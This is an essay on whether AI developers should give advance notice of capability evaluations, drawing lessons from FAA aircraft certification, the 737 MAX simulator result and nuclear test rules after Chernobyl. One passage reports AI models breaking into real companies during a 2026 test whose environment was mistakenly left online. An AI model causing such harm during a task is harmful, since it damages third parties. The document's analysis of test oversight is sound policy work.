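# Advance notice requirements for AI capability evaluations

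## What would an advance notice rule require?

An advance notice requirement obliges someone to tell a named recipient about an activity before it takes place, but not to wait for permission. Aviation and nuclear regulators use rules of this kind. In artificial intelligence, the activity would be a capability evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, often something dangerous such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run most of these tests on their own premises, and outsiders usually learn of them when the developer publishes the results. An advance notice rule would require the developer to notify the recipient before running the test.

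The tests matter because large decisions depend on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how this works at the Forum's member firms, which are among the biggest AI developers. A firm writes a safety framework that specifies which capabilities would make a model too risky without extra safeguards. It then tests each new model for those capabilities and uses the results to help decide whether to add safeguards, continue training, release the model or hold it back.

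### One test from start to finish

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes how the company tested a new model for hacking ability. Google and an outside firm built 50 "capture the flag" challenges, each solved by retrieving a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Google focused on the 12 hardest, which it aimed at the level of an experienced professional. A typical one requires a working attack on a known software flaw.

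A model's test results depend a good deal on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort testers use to bring out its full ability. Google ran Gemini 3 Pro inside software that prompted it to plan and revise its plans. The model could run commands, write scripts and search the web. It got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

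Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, while Google's previous models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 using a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both without it, and counted them as solved.

Google compares such a score with two thresholds. Passing the lower one, the alert threshold, means a model may soon become dangerous. The higher one, the critical capability level, is the point at which Google considers the model dangerous. For hacking, that means the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Gemini 3 Pro's score of eleven out of twelve was above the alert threshold, but it completed none of a newer set of 13 challenges, each of which simulates a whole attack. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and was acceptable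 to deploy, and it kept its existing precautions against misuse.

Google used its own judgement to choose the twelve challenges, the number of attempts, how to treat the shortcuts, and how much weight to give the harder set. It says it built the harder set because it expected the old one to become too easy, which is plausible. But outsiders have only Google's word for when it made each of these choices, because it published the report after the test.

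Small choices in testing can move a score across a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats 0.80 as notable. Anthropic considered these scores together with other tests, acted as though the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and applied safeguards to match. But a different prompt or version of the model might erase a margin of 0.01. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without safeguards, because versions with safeguards tend to refuse such tasks and so appear less capable than they are.

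### Who tests, and when

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of that model in-house, but also let outside groups test it, including METR, an independent research organisation. Developers have brought in outside testers since at least GPT-4. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how developers should respond to dangerous test results, notes that OpenAI brought in the Alignment Research Center before releasing GPT-4.

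Governments also test models, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes agreements the American center announced in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Government evaluators can lose such access. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration for a time blocked American companies from giving the British institute early access to their models, then lifted the block on 11 October 2026. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister said a day later that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models.

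Testing starts long before release. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and test several of them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers have begun to build dashboards that track a model's scores in real time during training, so that they can investigate sudden jumps. A bad result at this stage may lead a firm to tighten security before internal deployment, meaning use of the model within the company that built it. Developers tend to test most heavily near the end of development, on a version close to the one customers will get. A model may also need retesting after release, for instance when its developer connects it to new tools or when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

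### Four duties, from reporting to approval

The mildest duty a government could impose is after-the-fact reporting, where the developer discloses a test or its results once the test is over. Anthropic's system card is a voluntary example. In early 2024, the Biden administration began requiring developers of major AI systems to disclose safety test results to the government, as AP reported in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*.

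The nearest American example of an advance notice rule concerned training, not testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of certain training runs. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government* quotes supporters of the requirement, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He thought it reasonable for a government to know what companies were doing when they were spending billions and talking about superintelligence within a couple of years. In January 2025, the Trump administration set out to suspend or eliminate Biden-era AI policies, as the article *US to evaluate upcoming models* recounts.

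Preregistration binds the developer more tightly by requiring it to file a dated record of the test's plan, measures and decision rule before it knows the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers sometimes do a version of this internally, writing down their research questions, scoring criteria and planned statistics before they begin. The Forum also sees a drawback, because testers often discover flaws in a design only while the test is running, and a fixed plan can then make them harder to correct.

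Under prior approval, an activity may not start until an authority agrees. In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to give the government legal power to block or delay the deployment of dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). Requiring prior approval for tests, rather than deployment, would be awkward because testing is how anyone finds out whether a model is dangerous.

A developer can give advance notice of an evaluation without preregistering it, or preregister it without giving notice. "We will test our next model for hacking ability in the second week of November" is adequate notice, but it doesn't commit the developer to any scoring method. A developer who puts a complete plan in a sealed, dated file has committed to the details of the test without notifying anyone.

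Few authors have proposed advance notice of capability tests as a rule in its own right, and most of the 2026 proposals cover related measures. In an open letter that CNA reported in October, about 400 scientists called for containment standards for models with hacking ability and a registry of serious security incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The arguments for and against a notice rule therefore have to come largely from these related proposals.

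### What a drafter would have to settle

The hardest thing to define may be what counts as a test. Google's twelve hacking challenges, at 10 to 200 attempts each, come to between 120 and 2,400 attempts on a single version of the model, and Google tested several versions. A law could require notice of every attempt, of every run (one execution of one test on one version), or of the whole campaign, and these are very different burdens. The real-time dashboards add to the difficulty, because a developer that measures its model continuously has no clear point at which a test begins. Drafters also have no settled scientific definition to borrow. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects to a proposed federal framework on the ground that even hacking and weapons-related capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation.

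A rule could cover only tests for credit, meaning tests whose results the developer will rely on in a safety claim or a decision, and exempt exploratory tests. This would reduce the number of notices, but it would also give developers a reason to call a test exploratory until they get a result they like.

The rule would also need to specify who receives the notice. This could be a regulator, a government testing institute, an outside evaluator, the people whose computers might be harmed if something goes wrong, or the public. A regulator with no technical staff can do little with a notice beyond keeping it on record.

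A thirty-day notice period would be longer than most of the tests described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The institute sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work took one to two weeks, and the most intensive could take several weeks. The institute moves up a tier when a quick test finds something worrying, so it cannot know that the second test is needed until it has the first result. A rigid waiting period would therefore especially delay the follow-up tests that matter most.

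A notice could range from naming only the subject ("biology") to giving the full protocol, including the tasks, tools, number of attempts and pass mark. A more detailed notice leaves the developer less room to change its plans later, but the developer will have to file more amendments when tasks turn out to be broken.

How much detail a notice should include depends on whether it is public. The AI Security Institute points out that detailed risk modelling often involves highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm. A full plan for a biological test may contain such information, which is a good reason not to publish the plan. A confidential notice avoids that danger, but everyone else must then trust the recipient to read it and act on it.

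### What notice could be for

None of these choices has a right answer until someone says what the notice is supposed to achieve. There are at least four candidates.

An advance notice rule could produce an honest record of testing. If developers can run many tests and publish only the flattering results, a dated list of planned tests shows which results are missing. For this purpose, the notice has to list every test the developer wants credit for and specify the measure and pass mark for each. It could be filed just one minute before the test, and nobody would have to open it until the results are out.

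Advance notice could let outsiders observe an evaluation, comment on its method or add their own tests. Independent testers offer a check that a developer can't provide itself, because they choose for themselves which risks to examine and have no product to sell. To contribute, outsiders need days or weeks of notice, enough detail to criticise the method and, above all, access to the model, without which the notice is of little use to them.

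Notice could also warn people whom a test might harm. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests in 2026, after a testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, and two of those companies learned of the breach from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). A company in that position needs to know when the test will run, what the traffic will look like and whom to call, but not the pass mark. However, a developer that believes its test is sealed off would not know whom to warn.

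Finally, notice could give governments time to prepare. The AI Security Institute counts government preparedness among the main benefits of independent testing, and the preparations can be slow. The British measures that Tech.eu reported include possible changes to legislation on the security of essential services such as hospitals. A ministry notified a week before a week-long test would have only about two weeks before the result. If the aim is preparation, notice of a large training run seems more useful, since it arrives earlier and the government needs only a rough idea of what the model may be able to do.

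A rule that serves one of these aims well can be nearly useless for another. A sealed file that keeps a developer honest gives a hospital no warning. Publishing a protocol lets academics find flaws in a biology test, but it may also instruct someone who would misuse it. If the notice goes only to a regulator, a company hit by a stray attack will learn of it only afterwards, as Anthropic's victims did. A long waiting period suits ministries and reviewers, but it would delay the urgent second test that should follow a frightening first result.

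## How do aviation regulators learn of tests before they are flown?

Aviation regulators handle these aims separately. A manufacturer that wants a test to count towards approval of its aircraft must agree the details with the regulator beforehand. A manufacturer that is still experimenting needs permission to fly, but only has to describe its experiments in outline. It can work in a simulator without permission. Pilots who might fly through the area of a hazardous activity get a short warning of where and when it will happen.

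In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the important tests in advance mainly because companies need its agreement to them during type certification, the process for approving aircraft designs. The rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR). FAA officials apply them with the help of an internal order, *Type Certification* (2023).

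### From the certification plan to the official flight

The FAA encourages companies to brief it on a new design before they apply, partly so that it can start planning staffing. The application must include a certification plan that explains how the company will show that the aircraft meets each safety rule. The company may propose a ground test, a flight test, an analysis or a comparison with an existing design. The plan also lists the test articles, meaning the parts or aircraft the company will test, and gives a schedule with completion dates.

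The first plan for a complex project will have gaps, but the company must fill them before the testing phase begins and keep the plan current throughout. An application for an airliner normally stays valid for five years, so the FAA can know about a test in outline years before anyone runs it.

Each test the company uses to show compliance then needs its own test plan. The FAA expects the plan to describe the items under test, the equipment and its calibration, the relevant safety standards, and a step-by-step procedure with defined pass/fail criteria. An FAA engineer or pilot approves the plan before the test starts. This prior approval includes most of what preregistration would require, since the company commits to a method and pass/fail criteria before the official result exists.

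Under the order, the company need only submit its test plan "early enough" for officials to review and approve it. The order's deadlines of two and four business days apply to forwarding inspection requests from one office to another, and they don't guarantee the FAA any minimum warning of a test. A fixed notice period is probably unnecessary, because a company that files late delays its own certificate.

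An approved plan is of little use if the company then tests something other than the aircraft it intends to sell, so the company must inspect every test article against the design and sign a statement that the two match. FAA inspectors check its work. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests*, the company may not change the article between showing that it matches the design and presenting it to the FAA without the FAA's authorisation.

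Inspectors also check software version numbers, look for records that the program came from the released source code, and verify the loaded copy, for example with a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does). Once an aircraft has had its official ground inspection, the company shouldn't do further work on it without the inspector's agreement. After an endurance test, the company shouldn't clean the test article or take it apart until the inspector arrives.

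Section 21.33 also lets the FAA conduct any inspection and any flight or ground test it needs to determine compliance. An official who witnesses a test checks that the company follows the approved procedure and that the instruments seem to be producing valid data, then signs a record of the results. If the test is long, the witness may choose to attend only the critical parts and examine the tested article afterwards.

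Before official flight testing begins, section 21.35 also requires the company to show that the aircraft meets the structural rules and matches its design, finish the necessary ground tests, and send the FAA a report of its own flight tests. The FAA reviews the report and chooses which results its pilots will check by repeating the tests. It then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows official flight testing to begin. Sometimes the FAA agrees to fly certain tests jointly with the company instead of waiting for its results.

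The company must suspend these flights if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to fly one of them, or if someone finds a fault that would make further flying unduly hazardous or the data meaningless. For most aircraft, the programme includes at least 150 hours of flying to check reliability. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before.

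European rules are similar. Under rule 21.A.33 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the applicant checks the test article and measuring equipment before a compliance test and issues a statement of conformity, which lists any way they don't conform and explains why this won't affect the result. EASA may witness the test or carry it out itself. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) inherited the European framework, and the CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* requires companies to fly certification tests under conditions the regulator specifies.

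The FAA acknowledges in its order that heavy workloads limit its involvement to a small fraction of certification work. It keeps the novel and safety-critical questions for itself and delegates many others to designees, who are often employees of the manufacturer with authority to act on the FAA's behalf. Officials may review some of the designees' work, but under the order they must not tell the company which parts they plan to review. This seems sensible, since a company might take less care over work it knew would not be reviewed.

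### Test flights that don't count

The phrase "test for credit" comes from this system. In its order, the FAA uses "certification credit" for already approved data that an applicant wants to reuse. By extension, a new test counts for credit if the company can rely on its result to show that the aircraft complies with a rule.

A company can't claim that credit for every flight. The FAA treats the results of research and development flights as outside the type certification process. It also warns that nobody can determine the validity of flight data from an aircraft that doesn't represent the final design. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, a company must demonstrate an airliner's flying qualities by testing an aircraft of the type it wants certified, or by equally accurate calculations based on such tests. It must do this for each appropriate combination of weight and balance.

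The distinction lets engineers try a wing shape, find that it works badly and change it without asking an official to approve a pass mark for either version. They have to settle on a design and a method only when they want credit for a test. Official approval still depends partly on the company's own flying, however. The company must report on its own flight tests before official testing can begin, and to get a Class I provisional certificate, a temporary early approval, it must show that a prototype has flown for at least 50 hours under an experimental certificate or military supervision.

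Most development flights need an experimental certificate. Sections 21.191 to 21.195 of the regulations cover these certificates. The permitted purposes include research and development, showing compliance with the rules, training crews and demonstrating the aircraft to customers. For an experimental programme, the applicant states the purpose, the estimated flying time or number of flights, and the area where the aircraft will fly, and supplies drawings or photographs of it. A company must normally have flown a new aircraft for at least 50 hours before demonstrating it to customers.

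The FAA thus learns where an unproven aircraft will be flying and for what purpose. One certificate can cover many flights, and the company doesn't have to file a pass mark for each flight or get approval each time it changes an experiment. The FAA can attach operating limits to protect people on the ground, and a separate rule confines flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. These restrictions make sense even if the FAA never looks at the test data, because a crash is dangerous whether or not the flight counts toward certification.

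### Warning the people in the way

Before flying an experimental aircraft, the applicant must also notify air traffic officials. The FAA lists the aircraft's type, engines, weight, average rate of climb, and maximum cruising and landing speeds as what the notice should contain, but not what the engineers hope to learn. Controllers need the details about the aircraft to keep other traffic at a safe distance.

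Other airspace users get warnings from short official bulletins called NOTAMs, which tell pilots about closed runways, rocket launches, military exercises and other hazards. Part 101 of the US aviation regulations requires anyone launching a larger amateur rocket to notify the nearest air traffic facility between 24 hours and three days beforehand. International standards call for at least seven days' notice of activities that require temporary airspace restrictions, except in emergencies.

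The rocket rule also limits how early notice can be given. A warning sent two months early is likely to be out of date by the launch, and pilots who see too many outdated warnings will stop reading them. Someone reviewing a test plan, however, would welcome two months' notice because it allows more time for the review.

Hazard notices also work without anyone judging whether the experiment is a good one. If a rocket may pass through an area between nine and ten in the morning, pilots fly around that area. The organiser knows the place and time, which is most of what the people at risk need to know.

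### A slow response in a simulator

In 2012, while developing the 737 MAX, Boeing tested a failure of new flight-control software in a flight simulator. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was designed to push the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain conditions. In the simulation, MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and described the outcome as catastrophic.

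The US House Transportation Committee recounts this in its September 2020 final report on the aircraft. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the slow result, and it appeared in the company's internal documents for years afterwards. According to the committee, however, Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, the airlines buying the aircraft and their pilots.

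Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew struggled to respond.

The simulator session showed that the safety of the design depended on a quick reaction from the pilot, and that a professional test pilot could fail to provide one. Boeing's documents put the typical reaction at about four seconds, and a regulator deciding how much to rely on that assumption would have wanted to know about the session. The session was not enough to predict the crashes, because it was only one slow response. Boeing also changed MCAS in 2016, giving it more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speeds, so the software that failed in service was slightly different from the software in the simulator.

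Advance notice would not by itself have revealed the ten seconds. If Boeing had been required to tell the FAA, "We will simulate MCAS failures in November," the FAA would have known that a session was coming but not its result, because the pilot hadn't flown it yet. An official might have attended, or phoned afterwards to ask how it went, which would have been valuable. But someone would first have had to pick out that notice from the great many for a new airliner.

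Boeing's description of MCAS would have made the system harder to spot. The committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training, and proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The FAA decides where to focus partly from the manufacturer's description of the design, and a notice from Boeing would probably have used the same description.

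Who receives the notice also matters. According to the committee, several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew about the slow response and did not report it. If the notice had gone to such employees, the FAA would have formally received it without its own officials knowing.

Advance notice alone probably wouldn't have been enough. A duty to announce the session and then report its result would have been much more likely to work, because the FAA could have asked about any session whose result never arrived. Even that duty would not have applied if it covered only tests for credit and Boeing had classed the session as development work. The existing duty in section 21.3 to report failures within 24 hours would not have helped either, since it concerns failures and defects in products, not discoveries in a simulator.

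Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires companies seeking approval for an airliner to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's direct input. They must also disclose any such information they discover later in the process. This requirement addresses what went wrong with MCAS more directly than a schedule of simulator sessions would, but it relies on the company to recognise what is safety-critical and disclose it.

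### What carries over to AI

Some of these arrangements would suit AI well. A developer could write a test plan with a pass mark, and a checksum can identify a saved version of a model as reliably as it identifies flight software. The rule that the test article must match the design would also be useful, because AI developers don't always test the final model. Anthropic, for instance, took some of its biology scores from an earlier version. An FAA inspector who found this kind of mismatch would report it, and an engineer would decide whether it undermined the test. AI developers could likewise report and assess every substitution.

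The ban on changes is harder to apply to AI. An aircraft manufacturer can freeze a design for testing because it will build copies of that design for years. AI developers keep training a model between tests, and after release they may connect it to new tools. Freezing the model from its first serious test until its release would stop them from repairing the faults that the test revealed, but if they could keep changing it, the approved result might describe a version that nobody uses.

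Test flights are also expensive and visible, which makes them hard to repeat or conceal. Each one requires an aircraft, a crew, fuel and a runway, and air traffic controllers see it leave. A manufacturer can't fly the same test two hundred times overnight and show the FAA its best attempt. Google, by contrast, gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 200 attempts at a single hacking challenge, and nobody outside the company would have noticed if it had run the whole set again the next day. The closest thing in aviation to an AI evaluation is a simulator session, which is private, repeatable and far cheaper than a flight. The FAA did not learn of Boeing's simulator result through the official flight test rules.

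The FAA also requires a company to fly its own tests before the FAA flies any, a kind of rehearsal that would look suspicious in AI. This does little harm because the company must report those earlier flights and the FAA repeats a selection of them itself. An aircraft's stalling speed also doesn't depend much on luck, so practice flights give the company little chance to wait for a favorable result. If an AI rule copied the official test but didn't require a report on all earlier testing, a developer could rehearse in private and announce a test only once it expected a result it liked.

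## How do nuclear regulators learn of tests before they are run?

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a planned test on the plant's fourth reactor. The reactor exploded within about a minute of the test's start. Soviet rules had not required the plant's managers to seek approval for the test from the regulator or from the organisations that designed the reactor.

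The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that works on nuclear safety, at first accepted a Soviet account that blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators. Its advisers revised that judgement in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which also reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission. They still thought the operators had acted badly, but put much more weight on the reactor's design and on weak regulation.

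### A test of backup power

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even when the plant has lost its normal supply. Chernobyl's designers planned to take some of that electricity from the plant's own turbine generator, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. The test was to find out whether the slowing generator could run the pumps for long enough.

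The fourth reactor had entered service in December 1983 without this test, although the commission thought it should have been one of the checks made before operation. An attempt on the third reactor in 1982 had shown that the generator's output didn't last long enough. The plant tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, so by 1986 a reviewer could easily have considered the test routine.

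The commission objected to treating these tests as purely electrical, because they changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the plant's protective systems. From 1984 onwards, the plan also included disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the reactor if normal cooling fails. The plant's chief engineer authorised that step in 1986. In the commission's view, the reactor's designers, its scientific managers and the regulator should all have approved such a test.

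Labeling the test correctly wouldn't have been enough to involve them, because the regulations didn't require their approval. But the electrical label probably kept attention on the generator. The commission traced the accident to the planners' ignorance of how this type of reactor behaves under the test's conditions, and someone checking only the electrical work would have had no reason to look into that. Boeing's idea of describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system could have misdirected reviewers similarly.

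### Could a review have prevented the accident?

The reactor had two dangerous faults. First, when more of the cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up, producing more heat and then more steam. The second fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction there.

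On 25 April, the operators had cut the reactor to about half power when the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test. They began reducing power again at 23:10. At 00:28, the reactor's output fell to about 30 megawatts of heat. The test plan called for 700, and the reactor's full capacity was 3,200. The operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, with nearly all the control rods raised, and decided to go ahead. About 36 seconds after the test began, an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission couldn't establish. The rods began to move down and the power surged.

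The IAEA's advisers believed that independent safety review, combined with formal approval for changes to procedures, would have done much to prevent the accident. They had in mind a thorough review of how all reactors of this type were designed and operated, not just of one test plan.

Reviewing the test plan might have helped, because some of the people the commission wanted consulted already knew about a fault in the control rods. Engineers had discovered it in late 1983, during start-up tests at a sister plant in Lithuania and on Chernobyl's fourth reactor. That December, the reactor's scientific managers warned that if power fell to half, for example because one turbine was off, an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction. On 25 April 1986, the operators turned off one of the two turbines and ran the reactor at half power for hours. A reviewer who remembered the warning would have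 had good reason to limit how many rods the operators could raise.

But those organisations had known about the fault for more than two years. The chief designer had proposed that operators should fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods, but nobody put the limit into the operating procedures. According to the IAEA, it was widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The organisations had left the fault alone at every plant, so they might not have stopped a single test because of it.

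The regulator was even less likely to step in. The Soviet Union had created its nuclear safety committee only three years earlier, within the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. Soviet authorities had also approved the reactor's design even though it violated many of their own safety standards.

Reviewers would also have read about a different test from the one that took place. A notice sent on the morning of 25 April would have described a test at 700 megawatts that day, and would have been wrong by half past midnight. The commission criticised the safety precautions in the written programme but otherwise found nothing wrong with it. It thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had done the studies needed to confirm this. The IAEA's advisers especially criticised the changes staff made on the spot. They held that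 when a test can't go as planned, staff should stop and evaluate any changes through a procedure prepared in advance.

The same disaster could have happened without any test. The commission described how a fault elsewhere in the plant could make the reactor reduce its power automatically. Within about an hour, the operators might have had to raise so many rods that trying to shut the reactor down would have ended as it did on 26 April. The operating procedures did not forbid running the reactor at such low power.

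Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, went further and argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the test had no influence on the accident. He had overseen the test and gone to prison for his part, so he had an obvious interest in arguing this. The commission supports him on one point. It found that while the generator was slowing down, the reactor's power did not rise until someone pressed the button. But the operators had raised the rods and held the reactor at low power to run the test, so the test can't have been irrelevant.

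A competent reviewer with the power to stop the test when the plan broke down would probably have saved the reactor that night. Advance notice alone probably would not have, and neither measure would have repaired the rods.

### Permission first, or a report afterwards

American plants also run tests that their designers never described. The main rule for these tests is *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, enforces it.

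The rule depends on the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses how it would behave in an accident. The operator must keep the report up to date. A test falls outside the report if it uses equipment beyond the limits of the plant's design, or in a way inconsistent with the report's descriptions and analyses. The operator may run such a test without permission only if the test requires no change to the technical specifications in the operator's licence and meets none of the rule's eight criteria.

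Four of the criteria concern accidents and equipment failures that the report already covers. The operator needs permission if the test would cause more than a minimal increase in:

- how often such an accident occurs
- how likely equipment important to safety is to malfunction
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Permission is also necessary if the test could cause a type of accident that the report doesn't consider, or make safety equipment malfunction with a result that it doesn't consider. One of the two remaining criteria covers anything that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel. The other covers departures from the calculation methods used in the plant's design or safety analyses.

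If a test meets any of the criteria, the operator must get the NRC to amend its licence before running it. If the operator concludes that the test meets none, it writes down its reasons and runs the test, keeping the record for five years. It must then briefly describe the test and summarise its evaluation in a report sent to the NRC at least every 24 months. A company with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a plant, must report at least every six months until the NRC finds that the plant is ready to operate.

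This rule therefore does not use advance notice. The operator either waits for permission or reports later, and the NRC may not receive a description of a harmless test until almost two years after it took place. This seems reasonable, because a regulator notified of every minor test would have little time for the dangerous ones. Inspectors can also check the written evaluations. The NRC's guidance, *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), covers which proposals require a written evaluation and which require the agency's approval.

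Operators decide for themselves whether a test needs permission, which is a weakness. An American plant would almost certainly have needed permission for the Chernobyl test, because turning off the emergency core cooling while the reactor was running would have meant changing the plant's technical specifications. The eight criteria are less reliable protection. Chernobyl's planners didn't understand how their reactor behaved at low power, so they could honestly have said that the test couldn't cause a new type of accident.

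### Sixty days to read the procedure

A new plant goes through a long series of tests before it reaches full power. The NRC describes what it expects of them in Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (revised in 2013). The guide covers the checks before operation, the loading of fuel, the first chain reaction, tests at low power and the gradual rise to full power. Its appendices list the tests, describe NRC staff's inspections and explain what a test procedure should contain. The guide describes an approach that NRC staff consider acceptable, but it isn't legally binding.

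Under related NRC guidance, companies applying for a combined licence should have approved test procedures ready for the NRC's staff to review at least 60 days before they intend to use them. The company's own managers give the final approval, and inspectors can raise objections but don't have to sign off on each procedure, so this is close to advance notice in the strict sense.

The guidance also calls for the system designers, including the reactor's supplier, the architect-engineer and other major contractors, to help develop and review the procedures. This fills the gap that the Soviet commission found at Chernobyl, where nobody was required to consult the designers. It also means that people who should know how the reactor behaves have reviewed the procedures before the inspectors see them.

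The NRC's (1996) draft plan for its own reviewers also covers the order of the start-up tests, the time between a procedure's approval and its use, and any overlap with test programmes at other reactors on the same site. The schedule matters because a good procedure can still be a poor choice if the plant is not ready for it, or if the staff who should supervise it are busy at another reactor.

### The schedule for construction tests

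A separate rule, 10 CFR 52.99, covers the tests that show whether a company with a combined licence has built the plant it promised. The licence lists these inspections, tests and analyses, with acceptance criteria for each. This resembles preregistration, because the company and the NRC agree on what counts as success before most of the equipment exists.

Within a year of receiving its licence, or when construction starts if that is later, the company must send the NRC a schedule for completing the tests. It then updates the schedule every six months, and every 30 days during the last year before it plans to load fuel. As it finishes each test, it notifies the NRC and explains how the result meets the criteria.

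The company must also give notice 225 days before it plans to load fuel, listing the tests it has not completed. The notice must describe the procedures and methods the company will use to complete them, with enough information to show that the plant will meet the criteria. Federal law requires the NRC to announce the plant's intended operation at least 180 days before fuel loading. People whom the operation may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing, and the company's notice comes early enough for them to see which tests the plant still has to pass.

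The NRC uses the schedule to plan its inspections. It doesn't authorise each test, and it has little reason to, because testing a pump before nuclear fuel is in the building is unlikely to hurt anyone outside. But the plant may not operate until the NRC finds that it meets all the acceptance criteria.

### Research reactors

The IAEA's safety guide on using and modifying research reactors, SSG-24, recommends grading proposals by their possible effect on safety, because requiring the regulator to approve every experiment would halt much of the reactors' work. An experiment that could have a major effect needs the regulator's approval and a safety analysis comparable to the one for the reactor itself. The operator can review an experiment with little or no effect internally. As with 10 CFR 50.59, the result depends on whether the experiment is put in the right category, and the operator usually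 classifies it first.

The table compares these arrangements.

| Type of test | Trigger | Recipient | Lead time | Power to stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual test at a US plant, higher risk | Meets one of the eight criteria or needs new technical specifications | NRC | No fixed period, but the operator must wait for an amendment | Yes |
| Unusual test at a US plant, lower risk | Falls outside the safety analysis report but meets no criterion | NRC | None; report at least every 24 months | No approval stage |
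| Start-up test | Company plans to use an approved procedure | NRC staff | At least 60 days | No signature needed, but the NRC can issue orders |
| Construction test | Listed in the combined licence | NRC | Regular schedules, and notice of unfinished tests 225 days before fuel loading | No approval of each test, but the plant can't operate until it passes |
| Research reactor experiment | Could have a major effect on safety | National regulator | No fixed period, but the operator must wait for approval | Yes |

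The most dangerous tests don't have the longest notice periods. A company gives 225 days' notice of unfinished construction tests because the NRC has to plan inspections and the public may want a hearing. The rule sets no notice period for a risky test at a working plant, because the operator has to wait until the NRC agrees.

### How far the comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Many of them are about weapons, the Cold War or international treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas the review covers.

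Hatz sets out the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and much of the research happens outside governments. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it is developing quickly and unpredictably.

She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not much alike. It can supply concepts, help identify policies that are likely to fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, several scholars have studied the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One lesson they draw from the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan is that countries will not accept an agreement that seems to lock in a rival's lead. This is a good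 defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear rule would work for AI.

Two objections, that AI differs from weapons and that private companies develop it, are weak when applied to the rules for testing nuclear power plants. These plants are civilian, and private companies run many of them.

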